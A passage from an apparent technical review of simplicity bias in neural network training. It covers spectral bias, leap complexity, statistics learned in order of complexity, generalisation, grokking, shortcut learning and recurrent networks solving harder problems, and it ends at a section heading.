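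There is some evidence of spectral bias in image classifiers too. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) reports that a convolutional network's decision boundary had only low frequencies at first and gained higher ones over thousands of epochs. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) developed ways to measure frequency in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and found spectral bias in both. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to lower the learned function's frequency close to the examples but raise it overall, which suggests that a good classifier doesn't need lower frequencies everywhere.

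The exponential formula holds only if *K* stays the same throughout training. This is nearly true of extremely wide networks, whose weights hardly move. In many ordinary networks, *K* changes as the hidden layers learn new features, and Refinetti and colleagues point out that approximations around the starting weights then fail early in training. Rahaman and colleagues' experiments do not depend on this assumption, so the evidence that networks fit simple parts sooner is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why they do.

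The kernel equation also explains why networks give a constant answer early in training. A bias in the output layer affects every example equally, so it adds the same amount to every entry of *K*. That raises the eigenvalue of the error pattern in which all outputs are too high, or all too low, by the same amount, so training corrects that error faster. A constant function has a frequency of zero, so the two theories predict the same order of learning here.

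### Few new variables at a time

The next definition of "simple" applies to functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Suppose an input has *d* numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The network has to find out which three of the *d* numbers matter. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, argue that the difficulty depends on how many relevant variables the network has to find at once.

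A function can be written as a sum of products of variables. Its leap is the largest number of new variables that any product adds to those before it, when the products are in the order that makes this number smallest. In *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, each product adds one new variable, so the leap is 1. The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone adds three variables at once, so its leap is 3 and it is harder to learn, even though its formula is shorter.

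A hidden unit gets only a weak gradient from the term *x*₁*x*₂ until it has learned the term *x*₁. The unit computes σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w*·*x* is the weighted sum of the inputs, and every weight starts at about 1/√*d*. The target's contribution to the gradient for *w*₂ is proportional to the average of the target times *x*₂ times σ′, the slope of σ at that input. For the term *x*₁*x*₂, multiplying by *x*₂ leaves *x*₁, because *x*₂² = 1, so the contribution is proportional to the average of *x*₁σ′. While *w*₁ is tiny, the slope is almost the same for both values of *x*₁, and this average is close to zero. Once the unit has learned *x*₁ and *w*₁ has grown, the slope differs between the two values, and the gradient for *w*₂ becomes strong. Then *w*₂ grows, which strengthens the gradient for *w*₃ in the same way.

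If *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is the whole target, nothing starts this process. The gradient signal for *w*₃ is the average of *x*₁*x*₂σ′, which is roughly proportional to *w*₁*w*₂, and so to 1/*d*. The same is true of the other two weights. Because each step uses one random example, a signal this weak needs about *d*² steps to stand out from the noise.

In general, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap *L* takes about *d*^(*L*−1) steps, though never fewer than about *d*. Every step involves computing a gradient with *d* parts, so the total computing time grows like *d*^*L*, or *d*² if the leap is 1. They compare this with kernel methods, which include networks whose kernel *K* stays fixed. Those need at least about *d*^*D* examples, where *D* is the number of variables in the largest product. With *d* = 100, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

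| Target | Leap | Examples for SGD | Examples for a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If we write a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1, the products *x*₁, *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ are the first three output bits of the prefix sum modulo two. For example, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is −1 exactly when the first three bits contain an odd number of ones. A network trained to produce every output bit may be able to use the early ones to learn the later ones, which it couldn't do if it were trained only on the last bit. The theory concerns networks with a single output, so it applies here only by analogy.

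The error of such a network falls in steps, with a plateau near each of a series of saddles. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the error can still fall in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. The gradient is very small near a saddle, so the error hardly changes while the network slowly learns to use the next group of variables. The error then drops quickly as the network fits the products that use those variables, and levels off near the next saddle. Abbe and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The length of each plateau depends on how many new variables the network has to learn to use.

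They demonstrate it on the sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. Each product contains all the variables of the one before, so the products add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The experiment used *d* = 100 and a network with 300 hidden units, and both layers were trained together using ordinary SGD with a constant step size. The network learned the products one after another, in roughly *d*, *d*³, *d*³ and *d*⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts.

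The proof covers a narrower case, in which the inputs are normally distributed, the network has two layers and a smooth σ, and the first layer finishes training before the second begins. It also requires an extra operation to keep the weights from growing too large, and the stepwise part applies only when each product adds more new variables than the one before. The conjecture also has exceptions, since certain exact choices of coefficients make a function with a leap of 1 much harder to learn than usual.

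Two further conditions limit what we can learn from the leap about real tasks. The inputs are independent, unlike neighbouring pixels or words, and the number of relevant variables stays small as *d* grows. Abbe and colleagues give an example of a target that includes a product of a great many variables. Each relevant variable also appears by itself, so the leap is 1 and the network soon finds them all, but it may still have trouble computing the product.

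### Averages and correlations before finer statistics

The last definition of "simple" concerns the data. The simplest statistics of a set of images are the average value of each pixel and the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at a time, and features such as edges and eyes are visible only in these statistics.

Refinetti and colleagues found that networks use low-order statistics first, and they derive this order for a classifier with a single unit. While the weighted sum of the inputs is small, the first few terms of a power series approximate the unit's nonlinear function σ well. Each further power of the weighted sum multiplies in one more input, and so brings in higher-order statistics. The first term turns the weights towards the difference between the two classes' average inputs. The second corrects this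 direction for the covariances, which gives Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method. The third adds nothing new, and the fourth brings in fourth-order statistics. The researchers say that this analysis does not readily extend even to two-layer networks.

For larger networks, they made three artificial versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a separate network on each, and tested every network on real photographs. The crudest version matched only the averages and covariances of each class and looked like coloured noise. The other two came from image-generating networks and were increasingly realistic. For about the first 50 training steps, an 18-layer ResNet trained on the crudest version was as accurate on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. With the second and third versions, the accuracies matched for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps respectively. They found a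 similar pattern in several other networks, including a transformer for images and a ResNet that had already trained on ImageNet.

Equal accuracy does not prove that two networks use the same information. The realistic imitations also do not add one order of statistics at a time. No series can do this beyond averages and covariances, because a distribution with any of these higher-order statistics has infinitely many of them. The curves also stayed together for longer than expected if the network used all the third-order statistics, which probably differ between the imitations. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the higher-order information affects the network at that stage.

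Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them throughout training on artificial ones. This gives more direct evidence of which statistics a particular network uses. They reasoned that a network that depends only on low-order statistics should still recognise a class from images that lack all the higher-order ones, and should mistake one class for another when their low-order statistics are swapped.

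For the first test, they generated images that matched a class's averages, or its averages and covariances, but were otherwise as random as possible. The artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person, but early in training the networks classified many of them correctly. On some datasets, certain networks were briefly more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. Accuracy on images that matched only the averages peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. In most cases it then fell, often to below chance, as the networks came to rely on finer statistics. It fell very little for handwritten digits, which are recognisable even when generated from only their averages and covariances.

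The second test used real images of one class, edited to have the low-order statistics of another with as little change as possible. In one example, a photograph of a Pekinese dog was given the pixel values typical of goldfish pictures, which turned the fur reddish but left the dog easy to recognise. With ten classes, random guessing would name the new class 10 per cent of the time, and a network that ignored the edit would do so less often. When the edit changed both averages and covariances, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, assigned more than 40 per cent of the images to the new class after about 1,000 training steps.

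The size of the network made little difference to these results. Most of the networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but the researchers also ran a network with SGD and momentum to check that the choice of method did not matter. The pattern is well supported for small images. Their explanation is more tentative. They write the average error as a series around the average input, which for a single input number *x* with average *m* is

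E[*C*(*x*)] = *C*(*m*) + ½*C*″(*m*) E[(*x* − *m*)²] + ⅙*C*‴(*m*) E[(*x* − *m*)³] + …

Each successive term contains a higher-order statistic divided by a larger number, so the later terms should be small at the start of training. They argue that it seems natural for the terms to then become important in order. This is plausible, but they do not prove it.

### The same test on language models

We can compute similar statistics for text by representing each token, such as a word, as a long list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for that token. The average of these lists gives the frequency of each token. The average product of two entries, one from each of two positions in the text, gives the frequency of a pair of tokens. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer combinations correspond to the averages, covariances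 and finer statistics of images.

They used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers published copies saved during training. They generated one kind of sequence in which tokens appeared at their usual frequencies but in random order, and a second kind in which each token depended only on the one before it. They then measured how well each saved copy predicted both kinds. Error reached its first low point sooner on the random sequences than on the second kind, but both low points came very early, between about steps 64 and 256. The error then rose until about step 1,000, as it had for images.

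After that, unlike for images, the error fell again. Belrose and colleagues think the models had begun to learn the statistics of each artificial sequence from its earlier tokens, which is called in-context learning. In support of this, the largest model became better at predicting later tokens than earlier ones at about the same stage of training, though they call this evidence correlational. They did not see the rise and fall with sequences based on groups of three or four tokens, although the error for groups of three levelled off at around the same point. The results therefore support the first steps of the order in language models, from single tokens to pairs, but are weaker evidence for later steps.

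### Where the four orders agree and where they conflict

Under all four definitions, a constant answer is at least as simple as any other. It has a frequency of zero, contains no variables, needs no statistics of the inputs and, if the network has biases or the inputs resemble one another, belongs to the strongest mode. Linear functions also tend to rank among the simplest, because they vary slowly, need only one new variable at a time and can use differences between class averages. We therefore can't determine which definition is right from the early linear phase that Nakkiran and colleagues found. That would require a task where the definitions lead to different predictions.

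Some networks learn low-frequency waves first, and others learn the largest waves first. In the experiment with waves of different heights, the tallest wave also had the highest frequency, and the networks fitted it last. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, found that networks learning modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) also learn waves one at a time, but start with the largest. The two studies used different tasks and architectures, and Kunin and colleagues' theory assumes very small starting weights, so the results don't contradict each other.

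Depth can change which input directions a linear network learns first. Rubruck and colleagues give formulas for the case where some directions vary more than others. A one-layer network learns each direction at a rate set by its variance, *v*, while a two-layer network with small starting weights learns it at a rate set by *s*, the strength of its connection with the output. Suppose direction A has *v* = 4 and *s* = 0.2, and direction B has *v* = 1 and *s* = 0.8. The one-layer network learns A four times as fast as B, while the two-layer network learns B about four times as fast as A, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A fixed kernel behaves like the one-layer network because its learning rates depend on the inputs and the architecture, not on the labels.

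Frequency and leap give different measures of simplicity for a similar reason. For inputs of +1 and −1, a product of many variables corresponds to a high-frequency wave, because changing the sign of any one variable reverses the sign of the product. The difficulty for a kernel method depends on the number of variables in the largest product, even if smaller products lead up to it. A network whose hidden layer changes during training can use the smaller products to avoid most of that difficulty.

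The leap can also conflict with the order of the statistics. Consider the target

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅*x*₆*x*₇

Going by the leap, the network should learn the last product, *x*₅*x*₆*x*₇, after the four-input product before it. The four-input product adds only *x*₄ to the variables the network has already found, and takes about *d* steps, whereas *x*₅*x*₆*x*₇ requires three new variables at once and takes about *d*². With 100 inputs, that means hundreds of steps versus tens of thousands. A network that learned lower-order statistics first would instead learn *x*₅*x*₆*x*₇ before the four-input product, because it involves fewer inputs. The mechanism behind the leap is better worked out than the series argument for statistics, so the leap is probably the better guide here, although Abbe and colleagues' proof does not cover this target.

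In recent work, Kunin and colleagues try to bring these ideas together by describing training from small weights as two repeating steps. Inactive units slowly turn towards the most useful direction available, until one of them becomes active and grows. The active units then adjust until the error stops falling, which changes the most useful direction for the inactive units. This process produces the same plateaus and sudden drops seen in deep linear networks and in Abbe and colleagues' experiments. Kunin and colleagues prove that it matches gradient descent with very small steps in one class of linear networks, as the starting weights approach zero. The theory covers only two-layer networks.

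Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define a rule's simplicity by the length of its description. A learner chooses the rule that minimises the total bits needed to state it and to correct its predictions on the training data. Suppose a crude rule takes 10 bits to state and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a more accurate one takes 110 bits to state and 0.1 per example to correct. With *n* examples, the totals are 10 + 0.5*n* and 110 + 0.1*n*, so the more accurate rule has the smaller total once there are more than 250 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks given more training data moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order. This is an order across amounts of training data, not over time within one training run. Refinetti and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their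 single-unit classifier, which used only low-order statistics when it had few examples and finer ones when it had more.

The number of new variables may matter less for transformers than for the networks that Abbe and colleagues studied. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which reviews recent work on products of *k* variables, describes a 2025 proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar that a single attention head can efficiently find the relevant variables where a comparable fully connected network cannot. This advantage makes sense because attention lets a network choose among its inputs directly. The review also describes a 2026 study in which transformers failed to learn from specially constructed noisy datasets because their bias towards simple functions was so extreme.

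## What the learning order explains about generalisation, and where it fails

The learning order may help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples do well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how puzzling this is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and again with random ones. One classifier, a small version of the convolutional network Inception, had about 1.65 million weights. With correct labels, it fitted every training image and got 85.75 per cent of test images right. With random labels and the same training settings, it again fitted every training image but got only 9.78 per cent of test images right, no better than guessing among ten classes.

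Classical learning theory explains success on new data by a limit on what a model can fit. A model that can fit few sets of labels but still fits the training set has probably found a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such a limit should have produced many training errors on the random labels. The usual methods of discouraging complicated solutions don't explain much either. When Zhang and colleagues combined random cropping of the images with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, Inception's test accuracy rose by only about three points.

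A network that can fit any labels can fit the training images with correct labels and other images with wrong labels at the same time. So some weights must be perfect on the training set and bad on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that SGD avoids these weights because of the order in which it learns. From an ordinary random start, it first finds a simple classifier that does well on new data. It then keeps this classifier while fitting the remaining training examples, so test accuracy stays high despite the overfitting. Rubruck and colleagues describe this as "locking in initial knowledge".

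### What the measurements support

Nakkiran and colleagues used performance correlation to measure how much the network overlapped with a linear classifier early in training, and found that this overlap did not shrink later. They inferred that this explains "at least part" of why the finished network does well.

We can put an upper limit on that part, because performance correlation can't exceed the linear classifier's information about the labels. On the task with the first and last five CIFAR-10 classes, the linear classifier's 58 per cent accuracy corresponds to about 0.02 bits, and the 18-layer ResNet's accuracy of more than 90 per cent corresponds to at least 0.53 bits. The linear classifier therefore accounts for less than 4 per cent of the ResNet's information about the labels. The rest must come from more complex functions, for which the evidence of a learning order is weaker. The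 argument is stronger for handwritten digits, where the linear classifier's 87 per cent accuracy corresponds to about 0.44 bits out of a possible 1.

If starting from a simple function helps a network generalise, starting from a complicated one should hurt. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks to fit randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out in each copy. They then continued training on the original images with the correct labels. With plain SGD, an 18-layer ResNet fitted all of CIFAR-10's training images from either start, but its test accuracy was 56.0 per cent after the random labels, compared with 84.8 per cent from an ordinary start. After the random labels, the weights also moved only about a fifth as far relative to their final size, just enough to correct the training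 answers.

This supports the idea that SGD keeps the function it already has, but SGD keeps a complicated function as readily as a simple one. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) explains why it can get stuck. When a network fits its training data perfectly, the gradient of every example is zero, so SGD stops changing the weights, whether or not the function generalises well. Adding random noise to the labels during training keeps the weights moving. With this noise, a network that began with a perfect fit and 48 per cent test accuracy came within one percentage point of the test accuracy of an ordinary SGD run.

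Liu and colleagues attribute more of generalisation to explicit penalties on complicated solutions. With random crops and flips of the images and a penalty on large weights, their ResNet reached 94.2 per cent after training on random labels and 94.7 per cent from an ordinary start. However, momentum alone, which does not penalise complicated functions, also closed nearly the whole gap (89.0 against 89.2 per cent). Their results are better evidence that the starting point matters under plain SGD than that penalties are what normally prevents bad solutions.

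### A rival explanation: the architecture

Some researchers think SGD has little to do with it, because most of the weight settings that fit a training set already compute simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examined untrained networks with random weights, each with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, a sample of ten billion networks would almost certainly contain no repeats. But some functions came up again and again, and all the common ones were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of 128 outputs.

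A simple function can leave many of a network's weights free to vary, so more weight settings compute it. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof assumes that a small network can explain the data, and that a larger network is chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit the training set. So many settings of the larger network compute the same function as the small one that they far outnumber the settings that fit the training set but generalise badly. With *n* training examples, the error on new data is at most roughly *wdWD*/*n*, where *w* and *d* are the width and depth of the small network and *W* and *D* are those of the large one.

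Valle Pérez and colleagues use an earlier bound that depends on the labels. Let *P* be the probability that random weights fit all *m* training labels. Suppose that training picks each function that fits in proportion to how often random weights produce it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/*P*) + ln(2*m*/δ)) / (*m* − 1)

Suppose there are 10,000 examples in two classes, and δ is 0.05. If *P* is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the error is at most 9.6 per cent. For random labels, *P* averages 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far smaller, and the bound rises to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The bound therefore differs between real and random labels on the same network, unlike classical bounds based on capacity. But it applies to SGD only if SGD chooses among functions in roughly this way.

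Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They used SGD to train a network to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 images, repeated this a million times from different random starts, and recorded each network's answers on the same 100 test images. They then took a million samples that fit the same training data, drawn from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that approximates very wide networks with random weights. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the samples. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers to the test images, but the 913 that appeared in both experiments accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs.

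The overlap is less remarkable than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem, because only about 167,000 sets of answers contain three or fewer mistakes, and both methods tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images. The error rates are stronger evidence, because the Gaussian process did slightly better than SGD even though it does not learn step by step and so has no learning order.

Researchers disagree about whether this holds for networks of ordinary width. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two studies with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and found that this network did worse on new data than one trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that typical weights that fit the data well did about as well as SGD or better.

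Pakman and colleagues studied the range between the two. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, about 76,000 of them in the basic version. Drawing random weights until all the training answers were right would have taken far too long. Instead, they ran a random walk that became less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited. This let them estimate how many weight settings produce each combination, and so the test accuracy of a typical perfect fit. For the basic network, they compared it with gradient descent on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes:

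| Training examples | MNIST, typical fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as data grow. The difference in percentage points does generally shrink, but the ratio of errors rose on MNIST. The typical fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It therefore isn't clear whether the advantage would vanish with more data, and 600 examples is still a small training set.

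Theory has not settled the dispute either. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies a simplified model based on multiplying matrices. It proves that gradient descent is necessary when the network is wide compared with its depth, because typical perfect fits then generalise badly. On the other side, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied how strongly random networks favour simple functions, and used that preference and the data to predict accurately which functions SGD would find. Pakman and colleagues add that weakening the preference made generalisation worse.

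The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns which functions are common among weight settings and the other the route training takes. However, if typical weights generalise well without any training, learning simple functions first can't be the only reason networks generalise. The order probably helps, particularly when there are few examples, but nobody has measured how much of the gap between gradient descent and random weights it explains.

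### Grokking: memorising first

On some tasks, networks memorise the training set first and find the general rule much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this effect in small arithmetic tasks and gave it its name. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a typical task, adding two numbers from 0 to 96 modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. It trains networks on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs and tests them on the other 7,527. The networks soon get every training pair right but do little better than guessing on the test pairs. If training continues, test accuracy can rise to nearly 100 per cent. In Power and colleagues' best-known example, which used division instead of addition, memorising the training pairs took less than a thousand steps and learning the general rule took close to a million.

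Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does modular addition after this change. It treats each number as a position on a circular dial, with an angle of *va* for the number *a*. Here *v* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the dial turns. The network finds the position of the sum using identities such as

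cos *v*(*a* + *b*) = cos *va* cos *vb* − sin *va* sin *vb*

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos *v*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the correct answer. A sum larger than *p* wraps around the circle, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract *p*.

The mechanism needs several values of *k*. With *p* = 97 and *k* = 1, the number next to the correct answer scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. Adding a second dial with *k* = 30 brings its total to 0.63, against 2 for the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues found that this general mechanism forms gradually, starting well before test accuracy improves, and that accuracy jumps as weight decay removes the memorised answers.

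Grokking still conflicts with two steps of Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, because the network's first solution does not generalise and the network does not keep it. One reason may be that modular addition has no easy part to learn first. If *a* is 60 and *b* is random, all 97 answers are equally likely, so neither number alone gives any information about the answer. The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has a high leap for a similar reason. By contrast, even a weighted sum of the pixels in most photographs gives some information about the label.

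This can't be the whole reason. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) includes a test on sparse parity, where the answer is whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones. That task has no easy part either, but training and test accuracy rose together. According to the paper, a delay occurs when the network can easily reach a memorised solution whose weights are much larger than those of the general rule, because weight decay then takes a long time to shrink them. The overall size of the weights in memorised solutions was, by one measure, about 3,900 for modular addition and 9,600 for modular multiplication, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long for multiplication.

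If we define "simple" as having small weights or a short description, the general rule is simpler than the stored answers, yet the network learned the rule second. Storing the answers to 1,882 pairs takes about 12,400 bits, whereas the rule fits on one line. Neither definition therefore fits the order of learning, but both fit the idea that long training with weight decay ends with a simple function. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) cites several accounts along those lines.

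We could instead call a function simple if gradient descent learns it quickly. Simple functions would then come first by definition, so learning one first would be no reason to expect good results on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues hoped for a measure of complexity that rises during training and also implies generalisation. No measure can do both in grokking, because the network learns a function that fails on new data before it learns one that generalises.

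However, grokking is not a good guide to ordinary training because it depends on the set-up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that weight decay was essential in Power and colleagues' experiments, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not use it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that the delay disappears when a larger share of the pairs is used for training. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that it can also disappear when the architecture matches the circular structure of the task. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes work by Song and Ye that treats memorising and generalising as processes with separate speeds. They found that grokking appears near the model size at which the two take equally long.

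Researchers still disagree about what causes grokking. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) lists several explanations they have studied, including competition between memorising and generalising parts of the network, a late change from a fixed kernel to learned features, and the effects of regularisation.

### When the simple function is the wrong one

A network that learns a simple function first and keeps it may still be relying on the wrong feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

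Several standard convolutional networks classified nearly all new images of this kind correctly. To find out which half of each image the networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images, so that it no longer matched the class. The networks had relied almost entirely on the digits. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference to accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to about 50 per cent, even though the photographs still showed the correct class.

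Gradient descent plausibly explains why the network learns little about cars and trucks once it has learned the digit. With the usual error function for two classes, the strength of an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. This probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, once the digit contributes a score of 5 towards the correct class. Each image then has about a seventy-fifth of its original effect. More images of the same kind would not help much, because the digit always indicates the correct class, so using the photograph as well would correct no errors.

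The dataset is artificial, and a perfect simple cue is an extreme case. When the cue is sometimes wrong, the resulting errors still produce gradients, which is how the networks in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments could move beyond a linear classifier. But Shah and colleagues also report cases where networks kept relying on the simplest feature even though a more complex one predicted the labels better. In such cases, the bias can reduce accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data. They also found that two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, can fail.

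Researchers call superficial cues of this sort shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should be suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems, because hard problems probably don't have trivial answers. The paper uses a small, low-capacity network to look for shortcuts. If that network does well on a difficult task, the data may contain a cue that will not hold elsewhere. This advice is sensible for object recognition but less so for arithmetic, where the general rule may be short.

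### Easy examples that fit more than one rule

Nearly all the accuracy figures above were measured on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. This includes the grokking results, where the test pairs come from the same table of sums as the training pairs and are no harder. Generalising to harder instances is a further problem, because two rules can agree on every easy instance and disagree on the hard ones.

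Suppose a network learns the prefix sum modulo two from strings that contain at most two ones. The rule "output 1 if there has been exactly one 1 so far" gives the correct answers on all of these strings, but after a third 1 it gives 0 when the correct output is 1. More training strings of this kind can't distinguish this rule from the correct one. A bias towards simple functions helps only if the correct rule is the simpler one for that network. For a network that counts the ones and looks up the answer, the two rules may be equally simple.

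Random 32-bit strings rule out this mistake, since they usually contain about 16 ones. But a look-up learned from these strings has no examples of counts above 32, so it could fail on longer strings, as the transformers did on unfamiliar lengths. Similarly, a network may learn a rule that works on all mazes like those in its training set but fails on mazes of a different design. An architecture that makes the general rule easier to learn than a look-up might help. For example, a recurrent block may be more likely to learn a step that works at any length, because it reuses its weights.

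## Recurrent networks that solve harder problems by running longer

A recurrent block applies the same operation at every iteration, so a network that learns a useful operation on small problems might solve larger ones by repeating it more times. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this idea. Earlier networks also repeated a step, but none fully answered the question.

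### Earlier networks that repeat a step

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced a convolutional network that applies the same two layers repeatedly, once for each symbol in its input. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best networks made no mistakes on test numbers of up to 2,000 bits. Two *d*-bit numbers and the operator between them take up 2*d* + 1 symbols, so the network ran for at most 41 steps in training and 4,001 in the longest test.

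Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks for each result, and usually only a few of them worked on 2,000-bit numbers. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, changed the design so that all their trained networks could handle inputs 100 times as long as the training examples, with less than 1 per cent error. But Price (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that high accuracy on long inputs does not guarantee that a network has learned a correct rule. One network multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly, yet could fail to multiply 2 by 2 when a long row of zeros came before each 2.

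The length of the input sets the number of steps in a Neural GPU, so a short but difficult problem gets no extra time. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed this restriction by adding a halting unit, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after three steps and averages its three outputs with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with the last weight reduced so that the total is 1. A penalty for each extra step discourages long runs.

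Graves tested the method on lists of 64 numbers, each 1, −1 or 0. The network had to determine whether the number of ones was odd, a task that later inspired the prefix-sum data. Without the halting unit, the network got almost 40 per cent of the lists wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the halting unit and a small enough penalty, the average error was below 5 per cent. But the test lists came from the same source as the training lists, so the experiment did not test whether extra steps help with harder problems.

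The closest precursor is NeuroSAT, a network for satisfiability problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained it to run for 26 iterations on each problem, using problems of 10 to 40 variables labelled only by whether they had a solution. When it ran for 26 iterations on new 40-variable problems, they could read a correct solution from its internal state for 70 per cent of the solvable ones. NeuroSAT also solved much larger problems when it ran for hundreds or thousands of iterations. *NSNet* (2022) compared several networks of this type, trained with ten iterations, and found that most solved more problems when they ran for longer.

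Satisfiability suits long runs because anyone can check a proposed solution by putting it into the formula. NeuroSAT's output also stops changing once it has found a solution. But NeuroSAT is designed for logical formulas, with separate units for variables and clauses, so the results do not show whether a more ordinary network can also solve harder problems by running longer.

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, found that a convolutional network loses little accuracy by reusing its weights when training and test problems are equally hard. On CIFAR-10, a recurrent network with 12 million weights was almost exactly as accurate as a 15-layer feed-forward network with 31 million. In one comparison on small mazes, recurrent and feed-forward networks with 20 layers solved 95.2 and 95.0 per cent of the mazes respectively. So if the two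 kinds of network differ on harder problems, it is probably not because one is better at mazes in general.

### One block, repeated

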